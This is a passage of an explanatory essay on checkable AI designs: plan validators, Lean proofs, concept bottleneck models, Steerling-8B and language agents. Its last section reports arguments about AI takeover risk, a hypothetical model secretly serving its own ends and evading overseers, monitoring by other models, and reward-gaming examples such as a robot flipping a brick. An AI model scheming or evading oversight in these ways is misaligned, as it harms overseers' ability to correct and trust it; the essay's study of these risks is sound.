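LLM-Modulo, the design that Kambhampati and colleagues favour, lets the network write the plan itself. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built it for scheduling tasks such as planning a trip through several cities. It works in a loop:

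1. The language model proposes an itinerary.
2. A format critic checks that a program can read it.
3. Other critics check one constraint each: the length of each stay, whether the flights exist, and whether the traveller is in the right city for each event.
4. If any critic objects, a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when every critic approves or after ten rounds.

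A critic is usually easier to write than a planner, and engineers can add new ones without changing the rest. Some critics can be people. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the critics' approval to the "no objection" certificates of NASA mission planning, where each specialist clears a plan from their own point of view.

An overseer can read the critics' code and the log of rejections, but can't see why the network proposed one valid plan rather than another. For example, a network that always sent heavy loads past the same worker's bench would pass every check until someone wrote a critic to detect this. A BDI agent that selects its plans with a neural network has the same limitation.

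When a task is impossible, a planner that searches exhaustively can prove that no plan exists, whereas critics can only keep rejecting proposals until the budget runs out. Language models have been poor at noticing the problem themselves. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on tasks that included impossible ones, such as a delivery to a city with no truck. The models recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts.

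A proof assistant applies the same idea to reasoning instead of action. In Lean, a language model or a mathematician writes a formal statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed logical rules. Here is a very short proof that the robot must wait:

```
theorem must_wait (Person Wait : Prop)
    (rule : Person → Wait) (seen : Person) : Wait :=
  rule seen
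```

The theorem assumes a rule, that the robot must wait if there is a person, and a fact, that there is a person. The conclusion, `Wait`, comes after the last single colon, and the proof, `rule seen`, applies the rule to the fact. If the model had written only `seen`, Lean would have returned an error, because `seen` is a proof of `Person` and the theorem requires a proof of `Wait`.

Once Lean's kernel accepts a proof, nobody has to read the inferences to trust them, even if there are a million. People still need to read the definitions, the assumptions and the statement to check that Lean proved what they meant. A proof is an unusually complete reason for believing its conclusion, but it doesn't include how the network found it or which other approaches failed.

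Translating English into formal statements is a weak point here as well. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a checker for translations of text into logic. Given up to three more attempts, a language model fixed 4.8% of 500 rejected translations when it simply tried again, 22.8% when it saw a short diagnosis of the error, and 62.6% when it could see the formulas that the checker would allow. In the last case, it was partly copying the answer.

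### "Why this step and not that one?"

A program can find out why a formal plan includes a step by deleting the step and running the checker again. If the warehouse supervisor asks why the robot went to aisle 8, the program can delete that step and recheck the plan. The next step then fails because it requires the robot to be at the entrance to aisle 8, which shows that the deleted step was there to meet that precondition.

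If the supervisor asks why the robot didn't use aisle 7, the program can substitute the supervisor's route and report the precondition that fails. If that route is also valid, the program has to compare costs. Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P on a home robot that had to take a mustard bottle from a coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can from a side table. The robot carried the bottle to the side table, put it down while it dealt with the can, and then picked it up again. Despite the extra handling, this plan had a cost of 22, compared with 31 for GPT-4's own plan, which went to the pantry first and came back for the can. A planner that minimises cost can report these two numbers as its reason. In LLM-Modulo, they would only be a comparison made afterwards, unless one of the critics had checked the cost.

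These answers may still puzzle someone with different beliefs about the situation. Kambhampati and others have proposed model reconciliation, which explains a plan by comparing the user's model of the task with the planner's. Suppose the supervisor believes that aisle 7 is clear, the robot's battery is full and the loading gate is open. In the planner's model, aisle 7 is unconfirmed, the battery is half full and the gate is shut. The program looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make the robot's plan the best one in the supervisor's model too. Correcting the status of aisle 7 is enough, and the battery and gate don't affect the route, so the explanation is only "aisle 7 is not confirmed clear".

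This method needs a description of what the user believes, which the program usually has to guess. It also tends to assume that the planner is right. If the supervisor has just walked down aisle 7 and found it empty, the comparison reveals a mistake in the robot's model, which the supervisor should correct instead. How much such explanations help people in practice is uncertain. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks and found that few had tested those methods on people.

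### What the checker adds now that models plan better

In early experiments, language models planned much more successfully with the help of outside software. Given a worked example, GPT-4 by itself found correct plans for 30% of Liu and colleagues' block-stacking problems, compared with 90% when it only had to write the problem file for a planner to solve. In Gundawar and colleagues' trip-planning task, adding critics raised GPT-4o's success rate from 3.4% to 40%. This somewhat overstates the critics' effect, because the model had one attempt without them and ten with them.

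Some of that gain may come from trying again. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) compares feedback with fresh starts under the same limit on rounds. Feedback did better, although earlier research on simpler, deterministic tasks had found that asking again worked as well as feedback.

Language models have since become good planners on their own. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new tasks, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the PDDL files and had no tools, and VAL checked their answers. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234 with a limit of half an hour per task. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with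 a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. It sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure, but it did nearly as well as it had with the original names on the four types of puzzle that it never recognised.

Whether a planner still raises the success rate depends on the model and the task. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had language models turn English descriptions into PDDL domain and problem files and repair them using a validator's messages. A conventional planner then solved the problem. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, tested a similar system with DeepSeek v4 Flash.

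| Experiment | Model | Task | Model alone | With planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Malfa and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Logistics | 49.3% | 100% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Logistics, disguised names | 7.3% | 100% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Logistics | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Sokoban, long corridors | 76% | 68% |
| Laule and colleagues | DeepSeek v4 Flash | Four mixed domains | 74.5% | 89.6% |

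GPT-5.4's scores without the planner look surprisingly low compared with those Corrêa and colleagues found for the older GPT-5. La Malfa and colleagues described the tasks in English rather than PDDL, which may explain part of the gap. They also had GPT-5-mini mark the answers, and its marks for the same set of GPT-5.4 answers varied by up to 12 points between runs. Marking errors can't explain the large gains, but differences of a point or two are too small to be meaningful.

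A planner can be of little help if the model makes mistakes when describing the problem to it. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and other reasoning models on a simple form of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Each map was a single straight corridor with one box, yet the models did worse once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. The researchers suggest that the models lose count. If a model has a small chance p of an error at each step, its chance of getting through ℓ steps without one is (1 − p)^ℓ, so a 1% error rate gives 78% success over 25 steps but only 37% over 100. Giving the models a planner helped only modestly, presumably because they still had to count the squares to write the problem file.

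Even where a checker doesn't improve the success rate, it separates valid plans from invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks. Without VAL, someone using its plans would have had to find the failures by reading the plans or carrying them out, and some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps. Validation takes far less computing power than running the model. As models improve, people will be more tempted to skip validation and will have less practice at spotting the plans that fail.

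### A valid plan in a wrong model

The guarantee covers only the world that the PDDL files describe. To measure how much this matters, Laule and colleagues had their system write its own domain files from descriptions that omitted all preconditions and effects, then try the resulting plans in simulated environments with the true rules. The planner found plans for 104 of the 106 problems. All 104 were valid according to the system's files, but nine failed in the simulation. A language model converted the plans into the simulator's format, and its occasional mistakes may account for one or two of these failures.

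In one of the four domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings on pegs. The models often omitted the rule that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another, so the planner produced plans that broke it. Laule and colleagues caught many such mistakes by having another language model read each plan alongside the original English description, without seeing the PDDL. When they removed this check, the number of plans that failed in the simulation rose from 9 to 28. The system's reliability therefore came partly from a neural network's judgment, which isn't guaranteed to be correct.

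The goal given to the planner can also be wrong. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports that six language models correctly translated between 92% and 96% of goals written by video game testers. If a goal is mistranslated, the planner can return a valid plan that does not achieve what the tester wanted.

Small choices in the domain file can have serious consequences. The warehouse action requires `(clear ?a)`, so the robot stays out of an aisle that nobody has checked. If the programmer had written `(not (person-in ?a))` instead, most readers would think the rule was the same. But PDDL treats missing facts as false, so an unchecked aisle would count as having no person in it, and the validator would approve driving in. The file may also leave out a hazard, such as a wet floor, and a camera network may have learned the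 wrong meaning for "clear".

Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model help draft the domain model and a human expert approve it once, so that nobody has to examine every plan. This seems realistic for a warehouse with a few dozen actions, though *TESS* (2026) notes that people turn to language models partly because conventional planners rely heavily on expert-written descriptions. The expert has to look for missing rules as well as wrong ones, and a validator's messages are little help in finding the missing ones.

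The problem file needs checking more often than the domain file, because a worker can step into aisle 8 a minute after the validator has accepted the detour. The robot should look again and recheck the precondition just before it drives in. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the older models they tested rarely did this when checking was optional. Only 7.3% of the models' actions followed a fresh look at the current state, even though the instructions advised them to look when unsure and a single impermissible action ended the task. The researchers conclude that the model should not decide whether to monitor, and that a validator should block impermissible actions before they happen.

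## Models that predict through named concepts

A plan validator relies on facts such as "aisle 7 is clear", and in most robots a neural network that processes camera images supplies those facts. A concept bottleneck makes part of that network readable by placing a layer of human-named features between the input and the answer. The model scores each feature, then computes its answer from the scores alone.

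Researchers tried this for recognising faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by building the bottleneck into modern networks. One of its models graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Interest has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on these models, 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

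### Two functions and two losses

Koh and colleagues describe the model as two functions. The first, g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x). The second, f, turns those scores into an answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is therefore ŷ = f(g(x)), and f never receives x.

In the warehouse, g would be a large network that takes in the camera image and scores two concepts, "person" and "wet floor", from 0 to 1. The function f could be a formula short enough to print on the robot:

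wait score = −2 + 5 × person + 1 × wet floor

The robot waits if the score is above zero and drives if it is below. Before the robot moves, a supervisor can tell from the formula that a wet floor alone will never stop it, because the score would be at most −1, and that a person detected with certainty always will.

The formula also limits what the model can take into account. A ladder lying across the aisle is neither a person nor a wet floor, so it has no proper way to affect the decision. Knab and colleagues state the assumption as y ⊥ x | c, which means that once the true concepts c are known, the input x contains no further information about the correct answer y. If the list of concepts is too short for this to hold, the model either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in scores that are meant to represent only the named concepts.

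Training requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer. It uses two losses, which are numbers that measure how wrong the model is. The concept loss L_C compares the scores with the true concepts, and the task loss L_Y compares the model's answer with the correct one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

| Training | g is trained to reduce | f is trained to reduce |
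|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c), before f is trained | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | The same sum, at the same time |

Suppose the camera network rarely scores "person" above 0.6, even when someone is in plain view. With independent training, f learns only from true values of 0 and 1, so it treats a score of 0.6 as uncertain. With sequential training, f learns from the camera network's scores and can learn that 0.6 nearly always means a person.

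Joint training lets g change its scores whenever this improves the answer. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network in which nothing in training keeps the scores matched to the named concepts, and as λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. The danger of joint training is leakage, in which a score carries information about the answer that is not part of the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found signs of leakage in jointly trained models.

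### Correcting a concept by hand

An intervention replaces one of the scores and runs f again. Suppose the camera gives "person" 0.1 and "wet floor" 0.8, and a supervisor watching the video notices a worker crouching behind a pallet:

| Scores given to f | Person | Wet floor | Wait score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the camera | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = −0.7 | Drive |
| "Person" corrected | 1 | 0.8 | −2 + 5 + 0.8 = 3.8 | Wait |
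| Only "wet floor" corrected | 0.1 | 1 | −2 + 0.5 + 1 = −0.5 | Drive |

Correcting "person" to 1 changes the decision without retraining. It also shows that the mistake was in g, which failed to recognise a person, because the formula gives the right decision once "person" is correct. If the robot had still driven in with "person" at 1, an engineer would have needed to change the formula.

A network trained to output concepts and an answer side by side may look just like a concept bottleneck. But Koh and colleagues point out that editing its concepts does not change the answer, because the answer is not computed from them.

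Changing a concept's value in the model shows how the prediction depends on that concept, but not whether the concept causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that uses swelling to grade arthritis. Swelling doesn't cause arthritis, but the two often occur together, so correcting the model's swelling score can improve its grade. That doesn't mean reducing a patient's swelling would cure the disease.

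To test interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the labels in their data. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. This suggests that a radiologist could improve the model's grades, although no radiologist took part. They made more optimistic assumptions in the bird experiment, where they assumed that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

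How a model was trained affects how well it responds to corrections. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten x-ray concepts, the independently trained model made the smallest errors, presumably because its f had learned from true values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. In a joint model with a very low λ, replacing the concept scores with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate, because the scores no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

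Interventions are also awkward if f takes raw scores with no fixed range, as it did in the sequential and joint bird models, because there is no obvious score for "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They also changed related concepts together, so that a person who identified a wing as red would not have to say separately that it wasn't black, brown or blue.

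The second function, f, isn't always as easy to read as the robot's formula. It was a weighted sum in the bird models but a small three-layer neural network in the x-ray model. When Koh and colleagues replaced that network with a weighted sum, interventions became less effective, and they could not explain why. A reader of the x-ray model can see which concepts went into a grade and test the effect of changing them, but can't read off their weights.

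### Four ways to change the bottleneck

Later researchers have altered almost every part of this design, often to recover accuracy or to avoid labelling by hand.

A hard bottleneck rounds every score to yes or no before f receives it. A score of 0.45 can convey more than whether a person is present, and rounding removes the extra detail. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as preventing leakage but making predictions less accurate. The loss of accuracy could be serious in the warehouse. If "person" is 0.45 and "wet floor" is 0.8, the original formula gives 1.05 and the robot waits. Rounding changes the scores to 0 and 1, so the formula gives −1 and the robot drives towards what may well be a person.

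A compromise is to treat each score as a probability. The program draws many yes-or-no combinations, with a person present in about 45% of them, runs f on each and averages the results. For the robot's formula, the average would again be close to 1.05, so the robot would wait.

One number may be too little to describe a concept. "Person", for example, covers both a worker kneeling in the aisle and one walking out of it. In concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022, the network produces two lists of numbers for each concept, v⁺ for when it is present and v⁻ for when it is absent. It also produces a probability p that the concept is present, and f receives the mixture p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻. An overseer who sets p to 1 makes f use v⁺ alone. The lists help accuracy because v⁺ can describe the particular person in the image. But nobody can read v⁺, so the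 overseer sees the probability that a person is present and not the other details that f may be using.

Hand labelling is often the largest practical obstacle. Marking 112 attributes on each of the nearly 12,000 bird photographs takes more than 1.3 million judgments, and the labels were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. Knab and colleagues describe two alternatives. Developers can use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to score how well an image fits a phrase such as "wet floor". They can also search a network for recurring patterns and name them afterwards.

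Knab and colleagues distinguish between choosing the concepts and detecting them in the data. Automatic methods can go wrong at either stage. For example, the list of concepts might omit ladders, or the vision-language model might score any shiny floor as wet.

The remaining variant adds a side channel, a direct path from the input to the answer, for whatever the named concepts miss. Suppose this channel is a network that adds a number s to the robot's wait score. When a ladder blocks the aisle, s might be 3, which would raise the score from −0.7 to 2.3 and correctly stop the robot. But the side channel could also respond to whether a person is there. If it has learned to subtract 4 when an aisle looks empty, correcting "person" to 1 gives a score of 3.8 − 4 = −0.2, and the robot drives in despite the correction. Koh and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest penalising a side channel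 for repeating what the concepts cover.

### From images to text

No short list of concepts could cover everything a language model might write about. Concept bottleneck large language models (CB-LLMs), published by Sun and colleagues in 2025, deal with this by keeping the task narrow. To classify news stories or reviews, Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to list the concepts, then trained a language model to score each text on them and a weighted sum of the scores to give the answer. A second version, which generates text, routes its computation through a few named concepts, such as world, sport, business and technology news, and a set of unnamed units for everything else. Training discourages the unnamed units from duplicating the named ones.

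Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that such lists are far too narrow for a general-purpose model. The company, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. The model has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. It writes by filling in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), instead of strictly one token after another.

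Nobody could label its training text by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic system called Atlas:

1. Software cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model tagged each chunk with 10 to 15 phrases. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups of similar meaning. A language model rated how coherent each group was, and about 17,000 failed. It named the others, and merging near-duplicates left over 33,000 concepts.
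3. A smaller network learned to recognise these concepts and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

The final list includes about 80 labels for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups. Nearly all the rest are topics, 38% of them in science and mathematics.

The labels are good on average but far from perfect. A language model rated each label's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5. Concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, while those assigned by the smaller network, which Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94.

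Guide Labs also asked human annotators whether the words most typical of each of 100 concepts formed a recognisable idea. The annotators said yes in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing who or what had written them. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. Atlas therefore seems good at naming groups of words, though some groups may have no clear idea behind them.

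An Atlas label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token. To learn from it, Steerling-8B combines the concept's score at each token, kₜ, into a score for the whole chunk, 1 − ∏(1 − kₜ). A high score at one token is enough to make the chunk's score high and match the label. For example, a chunk of three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gets a score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

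### Splitting a token's score

Before an ordinary language model picks a token, it has summed up the text so far in a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. It compares h with a stored list W_y for every token y in its vocabulary, and each comparison gives a score. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to write that token. Steerling-8B divides h into three parts first:

h = k̂ + û + ε

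The known part, k̂, is a sum over the named concepts. Each concept has a learned list of numbers, Kᵢ, which the model multiplies by the concept's current score, kᵢ. The unknown part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model learns on its own during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. To keep the sums readable, the finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token.

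Because the last step of a language model is linear, the score of a token splits in the same way:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

A single named concept contributes kᵢ × (Kᵢ·W_y). Adding up these contributions over several tokens shows which concepts contributed most to a passage. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, Steerling-8B advised against it, and the largest contributions to part of its answer came from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These are relevant topics but hardly reasons for the advice, since advice to buy the stock could have drawn on the same two concepts.

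The three parts add up to h exactly because the residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so they would do so even if the concepts were meaningless. They also do not form a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense, because everything in h still reaches the output. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier description, left the residual out of the sum. Guide Labs kept the residual in the final design because smaller models trained without it lost too much capability.

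The concepts matter only as far as training makes the model use them. Guide Labs randomly drops some of the residual during training so that the model cannot rely on it. One extra loss trains the unknown part to supply whatever the correct known labels leave out, and another penalises overlap between the known and unknown parts. Early in training, Guide Labs often replaces the model's own concept scores with the correct labels, much as in independent training, but by the end the model uses only its own scores.

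Setting kᵢ to zero removes that concept's contribution to the score, which Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* calls a bottleneck intervention. For example, if "Risk and Danger" contributes 0.9 to a score of 5.0 for the token "risk", removing it lowers the score to 4.1. The residual must keep its original value, because recalculating it would add back exactly what was removed.

The same edit affects all other tokens, sometimes in unwanted ways. A concept lowers the scores of some tokens, so removing it raises those scores. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept about publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. To prevent this, Guide Labs subtracts the concept only from the tokens whose scores it raises.

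To strengthen a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's list of numbers to the hidden state in earlier layers. The effect then passes through layers that nobody can read, so the formula no longer predicts it. Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts after the main phase of training, with a language model scoring the results out of 2. Strengthening a concept made it more noticeable than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). Further training, partly on responding to such changes, raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for the writing.

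### Five conditions and the share of the known concepts

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

- Nativeness: the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: their stated contributions predict, within a set tolerance, how the output will change when someone edits them.
- Validity: the edits stay within the range of situations the model was trained on.
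- Interpretation: the name and description of each concept accurately describe what it encodes.
- Coverage: the concepts account for at least a set fraction of the prediction, and the rest is reported.

Nativeness and agreement together nearly amount to dependence. Coverage is weaker than completeness because it allows influences outside the concepts, as long as someone measures them. Checkability requires interpretation, because nobody can check a concept whose name is wrong.

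The architecture ensures nativeness, and it ensures agreement for edits made directly to the concept scores. The other three properties depend on how training turned out. Guide Labs also says that the definition covers particular questions about the model and doesn't make the whole model understandable. The layers that compute the score for "Risk and Danger" are as opaque as those of any other language model.

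For coverage, Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the finished model's predictions. This figure combines the known concepts with the unknown ones, so by itself it is compatible with almost any share for the known concepts, from nearly nothing to nearly all of the 87.6%. It also adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores whether they are positive or negative. Three invented cases, each with a concept share of 87.5%, show how much this can hide:

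| Known | Unknown | Residual | Token's score | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +1 | +1 | 8 | 87.5% |
| +1 | +6 | +1 | 8 | 87.5% |
| +4 | −3 | +1 | 2 | 87.5% |

Named concepts supply most of the score in the first case and an eighth of it in the second. In the last case, the known and unknown concepts largely cancel out, and the residual provides half of the final score.

If the model's predictions depend heavily on the unknown concepts, an overseer has to find out what those concepts mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company names each one from the tokens it favours most. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings, or words for "you" in six languages. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's own numbers, the unknown concepts generally scored lower than the known ones, though the scores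 overlapped a lot. The names are post-hoc explanations, even though the concepts are built into the model.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the trained model made little difference on several standard tests. This is better evidence than the percentage, because it shows the model can do those tasks with its concepts alone. But it doesn't separate the concepts people can look up from the unknown concepts, which the model learned on its own. A more telling experiment would be to remove the unknown concepts as well and test what the model can still do.

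## Language-model agents that act on written goals and plans

A language agent contains an opaque language model but keeps its goals, memories and plans outside that model, as sentences in a text file. A scaffold of ordinary program code calls the model repeatedly, saves its output and carries out the actions it selects. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that people can understand such an agent in much the same way as they understand each other, even if nobody understands the model inside it.

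Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents all ran on GPT-3.5. Each resident worked like this:

1. The scaffold recorded whatever the resident observed as English sentences in a file.
2. The model scored these memories for importance and picked out the ones relevant to the current situation.
3. The scaffold sometimes asked the model for broader conclusions, such as what the resident valued, and added them to the file.
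4. Each day, the scaffold gave the model the selected memories and the resident's goals and asked for a plan. The resident followed the plan but could revise it as things happened.

One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day canvassing, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

The file resembles the belief and goal store of a BDI agent. A BDI program compares each belief with a plan's written condition, but in a language-model agent, a neural network takes the sentences as input and generates the next step. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the scaffold still determines each sentence's role. For example, a sentence functions as a desire because the code passes it to the model as something to plan for.

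"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" argues that giving agents written goals and plans makes them safer in three ways. First, people can tell the agent what they want without designing a reward for it. Researchers once tried to train a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. The owner of a language agent would just write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model wouldn't treat flipping a brick as stacking it. Second, the agent is less likely to pursue the wrong goal in a new setting. A system trained to open chests where keys were scarce went on collecting keys when it had more than it could use. A language agent that has been told what keys are for would stop once it had enough. Third, people can read the agent's goals and plans.

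### Personal and subpersonal processes

If a friend cancels a picnic because she thinks it will rain, you can understand her decision without knowing anything about her neurons. Her belief, her wish to stay dry and her decision belong to the personal level, while the activity in her brain is subpersonal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see the same division in language agents, where the stored sentences are on the personal level and the network's calculations are subpersonal. They accept that language agents may do little to explain the network, but think overseers often don't need that explanation. They also say their argument doesn't require the agent to have real beliefs, only to behave as though it did.

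That last condition is not guaranteed. Suppose the warehouse robot is a language agent, and its file contains "A person may be in aisle 7" and "Never drive towards a person". If the model scores the first sentence as unimportant, the scaffold may leave it out of the planning prompt. The robot could then drive into the aisle, though anyone reading the file would expect it to wait. An overseer therefore needs both the file and a record of what the scaffold sent to the model at each call.

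Even a sentence that reaches the model may not affect the plan as expected. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest asking GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, and predict that its answers would match how it would change the plan if circumstances were different. They offer no experiment to show that the plan depends on those pros and cons in this way.

### From 10% to 0.05%

To show how much language agents might matter, the two philosophers start from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of the risk that humanity loses control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with catastrophic results. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of four steps, each assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lowered three of them:

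| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than similar unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

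The reductions are illustrative rather than measured. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first judged that language agents lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately", then assigned numbers to those words in two ways. In the first, "very substantially" means a tenfold cut and "moderately" means a halving; in the second, they mean a halving and a cut of one quarter. The three cuts multiply, so the total falls 200-fold under the first reading. The estimates leave out deliberate misuse.

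The figures also depend on developers mostly choosing language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect this partly because such agents are capable and easy to use, and because governments, companies and consumers prefer systems they can understand. The lower estimate holds only if this choice is nearly certain. Even if language agents carried no risk, a one-in-ten chance that developers build AGI some other way, at Carlsmith's original level of risk, would leave a total risk of 1%, which is 20 times the lower estimate.

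### Objections and replies

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, and readers raised several objections.

One reader imagined a scaffold that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it on retrieval, so the file would contain "Do not write a poem" when the agent was about to write one. The reply was that stored sentences need not have their ordinary meanings, as long as someone can work out from the architecture how to translate them. This answer works well for a scaffold, because an engineer can find the reversal in the code, but less well if the network has come to use a phrase in an unusual way, since no line of code would reveal that.

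Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to treating language agents as normal agents. Designers tend to presume that these systems can keep coherent goals across contexts, but they inherit the unpredictability of the language models inside them, including made-up facts and vulnerability to prompts that defeat their safety training. The objection applies even though the 2023 argument requires only as-if beliefs and desires, because an agent that drops its goal when someone rewords a prompt does not behave as though it had that goal.

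More worryingly, the inner model could have aims of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future "GPT-10" that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own ends. They think this would be difficult, because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs. To pursue a long-term scheme, it would have to write it into the agent's memory, where people could see it. They also suggest having an older model such as GPT-4 rate how dangerous each plan is, or letting the agent act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

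Critics answered that a capable model could guess its situation from the prompt, where a list of failed attempts that look like its own first ideas would be a strong clue. It also might not need to store a scheme if it would arrive at the same one each time it saw a similar prompt. Others pointed out that developers would probably train models to act as agents, which would build knowledge of the role into the weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that this would be a different kind of system, and that they had claimed only that some ways of building language agents are safer. That is a reasonable defence of the architecture, but it weakens the risk estimates, which depend on what developers build.

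One reader also doubted whether such agents could compete, noting that human strategists draw on a great deal of knowledge they have never put into words, and that a language model may lack concepts that a changing world requires. Proponents replied that human thought may itself be sentence-like, and that new concepts appear slowly enough for developers to update the model. They conceded that language agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and proposed adding modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow skills.

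Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents are easier to align but argues that this is a problem, because terrorists could also give an agent its goal in plain English. An organisation that wants a bioweapon but fears an accident might also go ahead if it could check what its AI intended by reading its plans. Yum doubts that developers could restrict access for long, and suspects that the harms would outweigh the benefits because some of the harms are irreversible, though he calls this part of the argument speculative.

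Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that Yum makes the wrong comparison. Many of the benefits and harms on Yum's list, such as better cancer detection and wider surveillance, would happen with or without language agents, so only the difference that language agents make should count. The list also omits a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to prevent. Yum had argued that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when translation software garbles a name, but those systems are simple and the concern is about competent ones. The reply undermines Yum's conclusion that language agents do more harm than good. It doesn't show how much they would add to the risk of misuse, so that risk still has to be weighed against the 0.05% or 1.9%.

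### What reasoning models have changed

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini correctly predicted that language agents would spread. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes them as the focus of the leading AI laboratories and a vast number of start-ups. But several premises that made language agents look safe no longer hold.

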